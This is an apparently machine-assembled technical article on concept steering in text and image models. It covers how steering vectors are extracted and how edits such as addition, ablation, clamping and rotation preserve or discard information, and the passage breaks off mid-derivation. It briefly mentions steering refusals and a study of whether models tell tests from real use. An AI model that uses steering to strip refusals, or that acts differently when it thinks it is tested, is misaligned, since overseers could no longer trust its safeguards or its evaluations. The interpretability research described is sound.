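# Steering text and image models with extracted concept features, and what steering does to the information inside them

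## What steering is and what it could mean to lose information

Concept steering changes what a trained neural network produces by editing the numbers it computes on the way to its output, while leaving its weights and the prompt unchanged. Researchers look for a pattern in the computed numbers that goes with a concept, such as formality or happiness, and then add or subtract some of that pattern while the network runs. The technique works on both text and image models.

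Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, steered both text and images with a single vector. They used UniAR, a model that generates text and images with the same weights, and compared its internal numbers on pairs of sentences such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". The average difference gave them a vector for formality. When they asked for an email inviting a friend to dinner, subtracting the vector produced one that opened excitedly with "Hey", while adding it produced one that began with "Dear" and included the phrase "extend a warm invitation". They then added the same vector, built only from text, while UniAR was generating images. The images were full of suits, dress shoes and neatly stacked laundry, though none of the prompts mentioned clothes or manners.

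At high strength the vector changed more than the tone. An email apologising for a noisy party claimed that "the noise was not my fault", and the images looked washed out. Making an apology more formal shouldn't turn it into a denial, so something in the request failed to reach the output. The edit may have destroyed that information, left it in place but made it unreadable to the rest of the network, or left it readable but outweighed it. Telling these possibilities apart requires some knowledge of what the edit changes.

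### Inside the three kinds of model

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the model has computed for one token at one layer; in UniAR it is 4,096 numbers long. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write out one layer as two additions:

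x ← x + Attention(Norm(x))

x ← x + MLP(Norm(x))

The attention step brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each token separately, and Norm rescales the vector before each step. The running total x is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so an edit at a middle layer reaches every later layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

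An image encoder turns a picture into a vector. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One common version cuts the picture into square patches, runs them through a transformer much as if they were tokens, and outputs a single vector for the whole image. OpenAI trained it alongside a text encoder so that a picture's vector is close to its caption's vector. To label a photograph, you compare its vector with those of "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on, and pick the closest. CLIP doesn't generate images, so the effect of steering it appears as a different label or search result.

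A diffusion model does draw. As *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) sets out, a fixed process adds more and more random noise to a clean image, and the network learns to reverse it. To make a new picture the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, with the prompt guiding it. Each step is a run through the whole network, so one image patch has an activation at every layer for every step. The numbers get large. In FLUX.1, a diffusion model built on a transformer, an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels occupies 4,096 patches with 3,072 numbers each, according to Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. (UniAR isn't a diffusion model. It generates image tokens one after another, as it does words, which is why a vector from its text carries over so directly.)

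### Concepts as directions

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Steering assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, so that moving the point one way makes the text more formal and moving it the opposite way makes it less formal. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which networks represent all their concepts as directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some of them that way. The strong form has known counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one older type of network stored a token's position in concentric shells. The weak form has plenty of support but is so loose that hardly anything could refute it.

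Whether a concept looks linear can also depend on how it is described. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. The experimenters used linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained to read a concept from activations. Probes trained to classify the stone on a square as black or white were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, but probes trained to classify it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent. The activations therefore held the information in linear form even though the first set of probes often failed to read it.

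*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons to expect some linearity. Networks consist largely of linear operations, which distort directions little, and the repeated rescaling inside each layer favours information that doesn't depend on a vector's length. The paper calls the strong form of linearity "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts straight lines as a fair approximation over a limited range. In image models the range can be short. Butt and colleagues prompted FLUX.1 for five stages of a concept, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. The activations for the middle stages lay off the straight line between the two ends. When the researchers moved activations along that line, the picture tended to keep its original attribute and then jump to the final one.

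A second complication is that a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs more concepts than that. In superposition, the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Three arrows of length 1 lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, one for each concept. Each concept is read by projecting the activation onto its arrow. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½. A later layer that turns negative numbers into zero recovers the correct values of 1, 0 and 0, so three concepts fit into two dimensions. But if all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were.

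The same arithmetic applies to steering. Adding one unit of the first arrow to any activation in that plane also lowers the readings for the other two concepts by half a unit each. Real overlaps are mostly far smaller. Two random directions in UniAR's space typically have a cosine (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) within about 0.016 of zero. But there may be a great many of these small overlaps. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features, on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features for a single layer. Roughly 65 per cent of those never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that did. Concepts with related meanings also tend to have similar directions, so a concept overlaps most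 with those closest to it in meaning.

### The basic edit, and why it tests cause

Most steering uses one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector (a concept direction used to edit activations), α is the steering strength, and h′ is the activation that the later layers receive. A negative α pushes away from the concept. Additive steering adds the same αv to every activation the researcher chooses, regardless of h. Other edits remove a component or set it to a fixed value.

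A linear probe can show that a model's activations carry a concept, but not that the model uses it, because activations can contain information that correlates with the concept and has no effect on the output. Templeton and colleagues studied a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active on mistakes in computer code. It responded to a misspelt variable in Python, C and Scheme and to a division by zero, but not to a misspelling in ordinary English. To find out what the feature does, and not only what activates it, they clamped it, meaning they held it at a chosen value. With the feature at three times its usual maximum, the model answered a correct program with an invented error message. With it at a large negative value, the model answered a faulty program with the result the program would have given without the fault.

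Such a test needs a control, since adding any large enough vector may change the output. Zeng and colleagues took a vector for low image resolution, built from pictures, and added it while UniAR wrote text. In one example, the description shrank from 65 words to 36 and became vague, with the phrase "a blurry view of the city". Other vectors of the same size, including random ones, produced answers of 57 to 73 words, so the shortening was specific to the low-resolution vector.

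A well-controlled intervention can show that pushing along v is enough to change the output, but not that the model relies on v in the same way without the push. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) give a reason to keep these two claims separate. Possible prompts form a countable set, so the natural activations, those a model produces from real input without intervention, are isolated points in a continuous space. They prove that shifting one of these points by a steering vector made by averaging differences has zero probability of landing exactly on another, under mild assumptions about how the model began its training. The later layers of a steered model therefore work on input that no prompt would have given them. How much this matters depends on how far the activation has moved from the natural ones, which the theorem does not measure.

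### From faces to sentences

The idea began with word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave a vector whose nearest neighbour was "queen". *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015) applied the same kind of arithmetic to images. A generative adversarial network turns a random vector into an image in one pass. It is trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Arithmetic on the random vectors of single faces gave unstable results, but averaging the vectors of three examples of each kind made the results stable. Adding a "turn" vector, computed from faces looking left and right, reliably rotated new faces.

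The same work includes an early look at side effects, which are changes in the output other than the intended one. The researchers drew boxes around 52 windows in generated bedrooms, identified 200 of the generator's internal feature maps that responded to windows, and switched them off. The generator mostly stopped drawing windows and put doors or mirrors in their place. Image quality fell, but the composition of the rooms changed little.

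The method had its present form by 2019. *Improving Variational Autoencoder with Deep Feature Consistent and Generative Adversarial Training* (2019) averaged the codes of 2,000 smiling faces, subtracted the average of 2,000 unsmiling ones, and added the difference, multiplied by α, to the code of a new face. The smile appeared gradually as α rose from 0 to 1. The same arithmetic later worked on the activations of diffusion models, again with a smile as the example.

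*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) applied the recipe to the residual stream of language models. Earlier work had run a separate optimisation to find each steering vector for text. Turner and colleagues instead ran the model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the scaled difference during a new run. They called this method activation addition. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", and the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

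### Three senses of preserved information

That last sentence plainly loses the hatred it opens with. It is harder to say whether the model has lost it too, because "lost" can mean at least three things, and an edit can cause one kind of loss without the others.

Recoverable information is whatever one could in principle compute back from the edited activation, given unlimited skill and computing power. Its standard measure is mutual information, the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

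I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Let X be an activation and Y a fact about the prompt, such as whether it asked for an apology. H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before looking at X, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference between them. If half of all prompts ask for an apology, H(Y) is one bit, so the mutual information is one bit if X determines Y and zero if both answers are still equally likely given X. By the data processing inequality, no calculation on X alone can increase the mutual information, so a fixed edit to the activation can only preserve or reduce it.

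Mishra and colleagues build on a proof that two different prompts almost surely give a transformer different activations, so an unedited activation identifies the text that led up to it. Additive steering preserves this information, because anyone who knows the added vector αv can subtract it to recover the original activation h, up to rounding.

That standard is lenient, though. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with intercepted messages in cipher. By Shannon's measure, the ciphertext contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, since unlimited computing would break the code, but it is nearly worthless to an actual reader. The paper defines usable information as the reduction in uncertainty that a restricted set of readers can achieve. Processing can raise usable information, as deciphering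 does, and an edit can lower it even if every bit remains recoverable in principle.

How much information can be recovered from an activation depends on the method used to read it. Shi and colleagues consider two rare concepts, each either present (1) or absent (0), stored in one number as the first minus the second. A linear probe can account for at most half of the variation in either concept. A probe that also sets negative values to zero can account for nearly all of it, and is wrong only when both concepts occur together. A linear probe's failure after steering is therefore weak evidence that the concept is gone. A probe's success also does not show that the rest of the network can use the concept, because the later layers were trained on natural activations and may read the edited ones badly.

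Steering preserves behaviour when abilities and content unrelated to the concept stay unchanged in the output text or image. This is the sense of preservation most users care about, but we can learn little about the model's activations from it.

An address book shows the difference between losing information and losing the ability to use it. Suppose someone adds 3 to every phone number in the book. Subtracting 3 recovers the original numbers, but a caller who doesn't know about the change will reach strangers. If someone instead tears out a page that lists only a plumber who retired years ago, the number is permanently lost, but no calls go wrong as a result.

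The apology that turned into a denial resembles the altered phone numbers. The email failed to apologise, even though subtracting the vector at the first layer where Zeng and colleagues added it would have restored the original activation, including its information about the request.

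## Finding a direction that changes the output

In most work on steering language models, researchers find the vector as Zeng and colleagues did for formality, by subtracting one average activation from another. The calculation is simple, but the result depends heavily on which examples and activations they use. A vector can also separate formal from casual text almost perfectly and still fail to make the output more formal.

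### The procedure

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, wanted to stop language models from calling outside tools, such as a code interpreter or a web search, when they could answer without them. To get contrasting examples, they had GPT-4o write solutions to 60 training questions, with each step under a heading such as "Reasoning" or "Code". They ran the model they meant to steer on these texts and recorded its activation at the marker before each heading, where the model is about to choose the next kind of step. For each solution, they subtracted the average activation before tool headings from the average before "Reasoning" headings. They then averaged these differences over the solutions to get the steering vector, so that a long solution with many tool calls didn't dominate it.

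Next they added the vector at each layer in turn and picked one near the middle of each model for the full test. On maths questions, the vector cut Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls from 1.93 to 0.35 per question and its accuracy from 51.0 to 48.3 per cent. On questions that needed up-to-date information, accuracy fell more, from 56 to 45 per cent, because searching was useful there.

The final test needs inputs that weren't used in any earlier step, including the choice of layer and strength. Someone who tries thirty layers at ten strengths each will find a setting that looks good by luck.

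### Four ways to compute the direction

Write h⁺ for the activations of examples that show the concept and h⁻ for the others. The difference of means is

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

It has no settings to tune, which partly explains its popularity.

A linear probe instead looks for weights w that sort the examples. It turns the score w·h into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)) that the example shows the concept, and training minimises

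−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the rest. The researcher then uses w as the steering vector. If the two groups form bell-shaped clouds with the same spread, the best possible direction has a simple form, as *TopoSteer* (2026) points out:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two averages, and Σ (now a matrix, not a sum) is the covariance within each group, which measures how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. The probe therefore corrects the difference of means for variation unrelated to the concept.

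If the examples come in pairs, one can compute the difference dₖ = hₖ⁺ − hₖ⁻ for each pair and find the first principal component of these differences, the unit vector u that maximizes the sum of (u·dₖ)². Since u and −u give the same sum, the method needs a separate rule for the sign. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering software EasySteer, flip the vector if the examples without the concept score higher on it. Standard software subtracts the average of the dₖ before finding the component. That average is the difference of means, so subtracting it removes the shift the pairs share and leaves only the variation between them. Swapping the order within a random half of the pairs avoids this problem.

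All three methods look only at activations. A fourth trains the vector on the output. It takes texts y that show the concept, keeps the model's weights frozen, and adjusts v by gradient descent to maximise

Σₜ log P(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; h ← h + v)

which is the log-probability the steered model gives to those texts. This costs more computation, but the later layers now have a say in which direction comes out.

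No method works best in every case. Xu, Mei and colleagues compared the four methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With Llama-3.1-8B, principal components raised multiple-choice accuracy the most, from 50.6 to 62.7 per cent. With the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the difference of means did best, raising accuracy from 55.1 to 60.1 per cent. The probe did worst in both models, though in Llama it was only 0.1 points below the difference of means.

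### Why a good detector can steer badly

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. The later layers use the first to set the tone of the text and the second to set its length. A researcher collects formal and casual sentences that are equally long on average. The formal sentences have a mean activation of (1, 0), and the casual ones (−1, 0). Within each group, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, because longer sentences tend to sound more formal.

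The difference of means is (2, 0), which is pure tone. For the probe,

Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1]

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1]

Σ⁻¹(2, 0) = (5.56, −4.44)

which points the same way as (1, −0.8). The probe subtracts some length from the tone, and this makes it a better detector. Take a long casual sentence at (0.6, 2). Its tone alone is above zero, so the difference of means classifies it as formal. The probe gives it 0.6 − 0.8 × 2 = −1 and correctly classifies it as casual. If both groups are bell-shaped, the probe gets 95 per cent of sentences right and the difference of means 84 per cent.

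When each direction is scaled to a magnitude of 2, steering with the difference of means raises the tone by 2 and leaves the text length unchanged. Steering with the probe direction raises the tone by only 1.56 and lowers the text length by 1.25. Raising the tone by a full 2 units with the probe also lowers the text length by 1.6 units, so the text becomes shorter as well as more formal. This side effect comes from the length term that helped the probe detect the concept.

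A detector can use any coordinates that help cancel noise, even ones unrelated to the concept, but using the detector's weights as a steering vector changes those coordinates too. The example assumes that the later layers use the first coordinate to set tone, which only an intervention can establish.

### Comparing detection with control

In November 2026 Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how far the two roles come apart in real models. They built a series of directions between the probe and the difference of means:

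w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the probe, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. They tried the whole series on truthfulness and review sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They pushed along each direction only until it had changed the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by a small fixed amount, so that no direction could do better simply by disturbing the model more.

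Directions near the probe end detected the concept best, with an AUROC of 96 to 98 per cent, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the difference of means. To compute AUROC, one repeatedly draws two texts at random, one that has the concept and one that lacks it, and counts how often the first gets the higher score. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Steering was strongest when λ was at least ten times the typical best value for detection. For truthfulness, the best-detecting region gave only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference of means.

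Sentiment looked like more of an exception when the probe used longer texts than the steering did. In the first test, the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while steering acted on prompts cut off after 24 words. The best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and directions between the two steered 27 to 56 per cent better. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same short texts for both, directions near the probe's had 22 to 54 per cent of the effect of the difference of means, and the intermediate directions lost their advantage in two of the three models.

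They repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions lay further towards the difference of means than the best detecting directions, although the two ranges overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the difference of means hardly steered the model. The pattern is therefore well supported for these two concepts, but the exact best direction changed with the layer and the texts. Sadeghi and Becker measured shifts in the probabilities of answers and words, which can occur without changing what the model writes.

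A direction can also detect a concept but push the output away from it. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (August 2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such cases in attention heads, which work in parallel inside each attention step. They computed a difference of means for each head, kept the heads that separated the examples well, and steered them one at a time. For each of 15 combinations of model and concept, they picked out three vectors that worked in reverse. One of these, a vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B, had an AUROC of 0.97, yet the model chose fewer wealth-seeking answers as they added more of it. Because they looked specifically for such vectors, the 45 cases don't show how common the reversal is, but they found some in every combination they tried.

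Torop and colleagues also found a way to predict the sign without generating any text. They add the vector at one head and check later heads that also detect the concept. If those heads then detect the concept less strongly, the vector is probably reversed. The test correctly classified 82 per cent of a set of 90 vectors, half reversed and half normal. They then applied it to inference-time intervention, a popular method that simultaneously steers the heads that best detect a concept. Flipping the heads that the test flagged improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9 to 138 per cent. The three exceptions were all in Qwen. Nobody yet knows why the reversal happens, and Torop and colleagues treat the response of the later heads as a symptom of it.

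### AxBench and its ranking

These experiments cover a handful of concepts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), the broad comparison used as a reference point in later work, tested extraction methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma 2 models. For every concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that contained it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses without it. The steered model then answered ten everyday instructions per concept, five to choose the steering strength and five to score the result.

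A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, addressing the instruction, and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. If any of the three is 0, the overall score is also 0, as it is for a model that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignores the instruction.

Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. Among the methods that edit activations, only ReFT-r1 came close to them. Wu and colleagues designed ReFT-r1 for the benchmark. It trains one vector both to detect the concept and to make text containing it more likely. The difference of means steered less well, and sparse autoencoder features did worse still. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later used labelled data to select those features, which brought their performance close to that of fine-tuning.

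For detection, the difference of means was among the best methods, which seems to contradict Sadeghi and Becker. But Wu and colleagues scored every token and kept the highest score, whereas Sadeghi and Becker read only the last token. When Sadeghi and Becker switched to the highest score, their AUROC fell by up to 0.10. The concepts probably matter too, because a single word can reveal that a text mentions a bridge but not that an answer is true.

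### Which activations to use

The choice of token can matter more than the choice of formula. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) worked with 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, fields of expertise and love of particular places. They asked the model for its opinion of each of 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make it". Half the prompts began with an instruction that evoked the concept, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage."

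Every prompt ended with the same four formatting tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn. In Llama-3.1-8B, vectors from the first token successfully steered 74.5 per cent of the fears, while vectors from the third steered only 10.3 per cent. For moods, the third token worked better, with 99.0 per cent success against 72.5 per cent for the first. Someone who tested only the third token would have wrongly concluded that the model has no usable direction for most fears.

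Davarmanesh and colleagues used the model's attention to choose a token at each layer. Attention assigns each token weights that determine how much it draws from each earlier token. They picked the formatting token that put the most weight on the instruction, assuming that it carries the most of the concept. Success over all classes rose to 78.2 per cent, from 49.3 with the third token, which earlier work had used throughout. The best single token, which is a fairer comparison, reached 61.3.

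They made a further change to the labels. An ordinary probe labels every prompt with the instruction 1 and every other prompt 0, even though an instruction to fear marriage may hardly affect the model's view of some statements. They replaced the 1 with the attention weight that the chosen token put on the instruction:

y = Σⱼ A(t, j), summed over the tokens j of the instruction

With these graded labels, a prompt in which the token was mostly unaffected by the instruction has little weight. The success rate reached about 95 per cent when the steering vector was the direction to which a nonlinear predictor's output was most sensitive. Graded labels also helped plain linear regression, so the gain doesn't come from the predictor alone.

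All four formatting tokens come before the model has written anything. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this timing matters. The researchers added the vector in the same way each time and changed only the texts and tokens they built it from. Their targets included emoji-heavy answers, refusals and mentions of cats or coffee. Vectors built from activations at the last token of a prompt that requested the behaviour succeeded 48 per cent of the time, averaged over three models. Vectors built by averaging activations over answers that displayed the behaviour succeeded only 20 per cent of the time.

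Ye and colleagues' explanation is that steering works best with activations from a model that is about to do something, whereas activations on a finished answer mostly reflect what it has already done. This is hard to test with style, because a model halfway through an emoji-heavy answer is also about to write more emoji. They therefore tested it on 16 tasks in which the behaviour ends with the answer, such as giving the opposite of "big". Activations from just before the answer steered far better than averages over text that included the answer.

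### Dead, reversed and noisy directions

A dead direction separates the examples well but hardly changes the output. Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthfulness in Gemma include an example. At layer 21, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.968, and adding the difference of means shifted the model's preference for true answers by 0.561 on their scale. At layer 27, detection was almost as good, at 0.964, but the shift was only 0.046. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a dead direction. Because the effect can vary this much between layers, the first remedy is to try the vector at other layers.

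Sometimes the extraction code is at fault. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), a study of whether models distinguish tests from real use, describes taking activations at a fixed position in each text. That position often held the token that marks the end or padding, the filler that makes texts equally long. The corrected code located the closing bracket of the multiple-choice answer in each text. The pairs may also give conflicting directions. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which steers a model of particle collisions, notes that individual pairs can show strong responses that cancel in the average. An average difference much shorter than the individual differences is a sign of this.

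Running held-out prompts with both αv and −αv reveals whether a direction is reversed. Checking the sign against the training examples, as EasySteer does for principal components, is not enough, because all of Torop and colleagues' reversed vectors would have passed. A vector with the correct average effect can still move some inputs the wrong way, and flipping its sign would only swap which inputs those are. Torop and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering moved most inputs the intended way but moved between 3 and 50 per cent of them the opposite way.

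Dataset noise is harder to spot because the vector does change the intended concept, but it also changes something else. Suppose the formal sentences in the two-coordinate example had also been one unit longer on average. The difference of means would be (2, 1) and the probe direction (2, −1), so the first would lengthen the text and the second would shorten it. Matching the lengths of the two sets before extraction would remove the length component from the difference of means.

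Ye and colleagues built this kind of matching into the extraction. Their prompts ended with an unrelated question and the first words of a reply, and in Gemma and Qwen the activations were much the same with or without the request for the target behaviour (cosine similarities of 0.77 and 0.82). They ran each ending on its own and subtracted the resulting activation before averaging. Compared with an ordinary difference of means, this raised the success rate from 60 to 86 per cent in Gemma, from 35 to 55 per cent in Llama and from 58 to 73 per cent in Qwen. But the subtraction removes only what the two prompts share. A vector built from one of their instructions, "Answer with a short sentence about dogs", may therefore carry brevity as well as dogs.

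## What each kind of edit keeps and discards

The same steering vector can be used to edit activations in different ways. Adding a formality vector shifts every activation by the same amount, so the differences in formality between them remain. Setting the formality of every activation to one value erases those differences.

Assume that v has length 1, so the number v·h is the component of an activation h along v. An edit is invertible, and so loses no information, if someone who knows its formula and settings can always compute h from the edited activation h′. If an edit sends two different activations to the same point, no one can tell from that point which activation was edited.

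The table applies six edits to (2, 1, −1) and (−4, 1, −1), which differ only along v = (1, 0, 0).

| Edit | Formula | (2, 1, −1) becomes | (−4, 1, −1) becomes | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant, α = 3 | h′ = h + αv | (5, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, −1) | subtract αv |
| Scaling the component, s = 2 | h′ = h + (s − 1)(v·h)v | (4, 1, −1) | (−8, 1, −1) | scale by 1/s, unless s = 0 |
| Directional ablation | h′ = h − (v·h)v | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) | none |
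| Clamping, c = 5 | h′ = h + (c − v·h)v | (5, 1, −1) | (5, 1, −1) | none |
| Reflection | h′ = h − 2(v·h)v | (−2, 1, −1) | (4, 1, −1) | reflect again |
| Replacing with the mean μ | h′ = μ | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, −1) | none |

### Edits along one direction

Addition leaves the two activations 6 apart, as before, only if α is the same for both. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, study a variant that chooses α separately for each token so that the cosine between h′ and v always reaches a set target. With a target of 0.7, both activations in the table become (1.39, 1, −1). The formula is still h + αv, but the edit now discards the component along v, as clamping does.

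Scaling multiplies the component an activation already has. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that it therefore can't introduce an absent concept. For example, the activation (0, 1, −1) doesn't change at any s. Scaling up also pushes an activation with a negative component further from the concept, which is how −4 became −8. Values of s between 0 and 1 weaken the component, but this can be reversed. At s = 0.1, for instance, multiplying by 10 restores it. Only scaling by s = 0, which is directional ablation, can't be undone.

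Ablation and clamping each discard one number per activation. In UniAR, with its 4,096 dimensions, the other 4,095 numbers stay intact. Ablation is simply clamping at c = 0. (Clamping an SAE feature follows the same idea, but the autoencoder supplies the number to replace.)

An edit can remove that number without removing any fact about the prompt. It makes two prompts indistinguishable only if their activations differ by an exact multiple of v, and natural activations usually differ in many other ways too. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose a model stores a fact y twice, as (y, y), and a linear probe reads the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a newly trained one can read y from the second coordinate.

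Jiang found the same thing in small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After ablating one probe direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited activations, and in 58 of 60 runs its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. Jiang then removed one direction after another, aiming to continue until no linear probe beat chance. In two pretrained models, deleting all these directions together reduced relative task accuracy by 71 and 89 per cent, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by under 3 per cent. The models depended on the information, but ablating one direction had removed little of it.

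Ablation can also damage other concepts. If another concept's direction has length 1 and cosine ρ with v, ablation shortens it to √(1 − ρ²). For the three arrows at 120 degrees, ρ is −½, so removing one arrow shortens each of the others to 0.87. If two concepts point in opposite directions, ablating one removes both. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built 30 small autoencoders in which two features, A and B, point in opposite directions. When they removed B's direction, the AUROC for detecting B fell from 0.853 to 0.499, which is chance, and the error in reconstructing A rose from 0.020 to 0.046.

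A slanted projection can remove B's direction and keep A's exactly, provided the two don't lie on the same line. Samanta and colleagues prove that any linear edit that does this must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. When ρ is 0.9, that factor is about 2.3.

Reflection keeps an activation's length. It also keeps all the activation's information, because reflecting twice restores the original. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes reflection as the usual way to switch a concept to its opposite.

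Replacing the activation with a mean is the most destructive edit in the table because it discards every coordinate. Any information the model still has about the prompt must then come from other tokens. Some experiments instead substitute the activation from another prompt. That activation is natural, meaning that some prompt produces it, but it contains nothing about the original prompt beyond what the two prompts share. Addition keeps the information about the original prompt but, by the theorem of Mishra and colleagues, almost never produces a natural activation. Whether an edit is invertible is therefore a separate question from whether some prompt could have produced the resulting activation.

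### Rotating by an angle and to an angle

A rotation needs a plane, which two perpendicular directions of length 1, b₁ and b₂, define. Write x and y for the components of h along them. Rotating by a fixed angle φ gives

x′ = x cos φ − y sin φ

y′ = x sin φ + y cos φ

and leaves everything outside the plane unchanged. Rotating by −φ undoes it. If the plane consists of the first two coordinates, a rotation by 90 degrees sends (3, 4, −1) to (−4, 3, −1) and (0, 5, −1) to (−5, 0, −1). The distance between the two activations is √10 before and after.

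*Angular Steering*, the method that made rotation popular, mostly does something else. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, take a difference of means as b₁ and choose b₂ to capture how that difference varies between layers. In their experiments they rotate activations to a fixed target angle θ, whatever angle they started from:

x′ = r cos θ, y′ = r sin θ, where r = √(x² + y²)

With θ = 0, both (3, 4, −1) and (0, 5, −1) become (5, 0, −1). All three vectors have length √26, but the edit discards the original angle, so preserving length is not enough to preserve information.

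What the model as a whole loses depends on where the rotation takes place. Vu and Nguyen apply it after each normalisation step, to the copy of the activation that the attention step or MLP takes as input. That input no longer contains the angle, but the residual stream does, because it still holds the unrotated vector.

Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters wrote coherent text at every target angle. Two models with 3 billion parameters often wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles, sometimes with refusals in the wrong language. Vu and Nguyen attribute this to interference between features that share the plane in small models. Their adaptive version rotates only activations with a positive component along b₁, so it discards the original angle for fewer activations, and its text stayed closer to normal.

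*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) offers another diagnosis, that rotating to a target angle changes the activation's length. Its proof shows only that the activation changes when θ is 0, which is true of (3, 4, −1), but the length stays the same. The paper replaces the target angle with a fixed rotation and applies it only at layers where the average activations with and without the concept have components of opposite sign. In eight models, the text's perplexity (a measure of how improbable it is under a model) never exceeded the paper's limit for unstable output, while the target-angle methods often exceeded it. In Gemma-2-2B, the share of repeated four-word sequences dropped from 82 to 2 per cent. Since the old formula already preserved length, the improvement must have another cause. It could be the angles that the new rotation preserves or the layers that it skips, but the experiment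 can't separate them because it changed both at once.

### How an invertible edit can still do harm

Addition loses nothing in exact arithmetic, but the later layers don't subtract αv before they read the activation. They normalise it. Most current language models use RMSNorm, which Vu and Nguyen write as

h̄ = g ⊙ h / √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d)

where d is the number of coordinates and g holds one learned multiplier for each. Apart from g, every activation leaves this step with the same length.

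Take two activations of length 10, both at right angles to v, that lie a distance of 1 apart. The difference between them is 0.1 of their length. Adding αv to both leaves the distance at 1 but increases each length to √(100 + α²). The relative difference therefore falls to

1/√(100 + α²)

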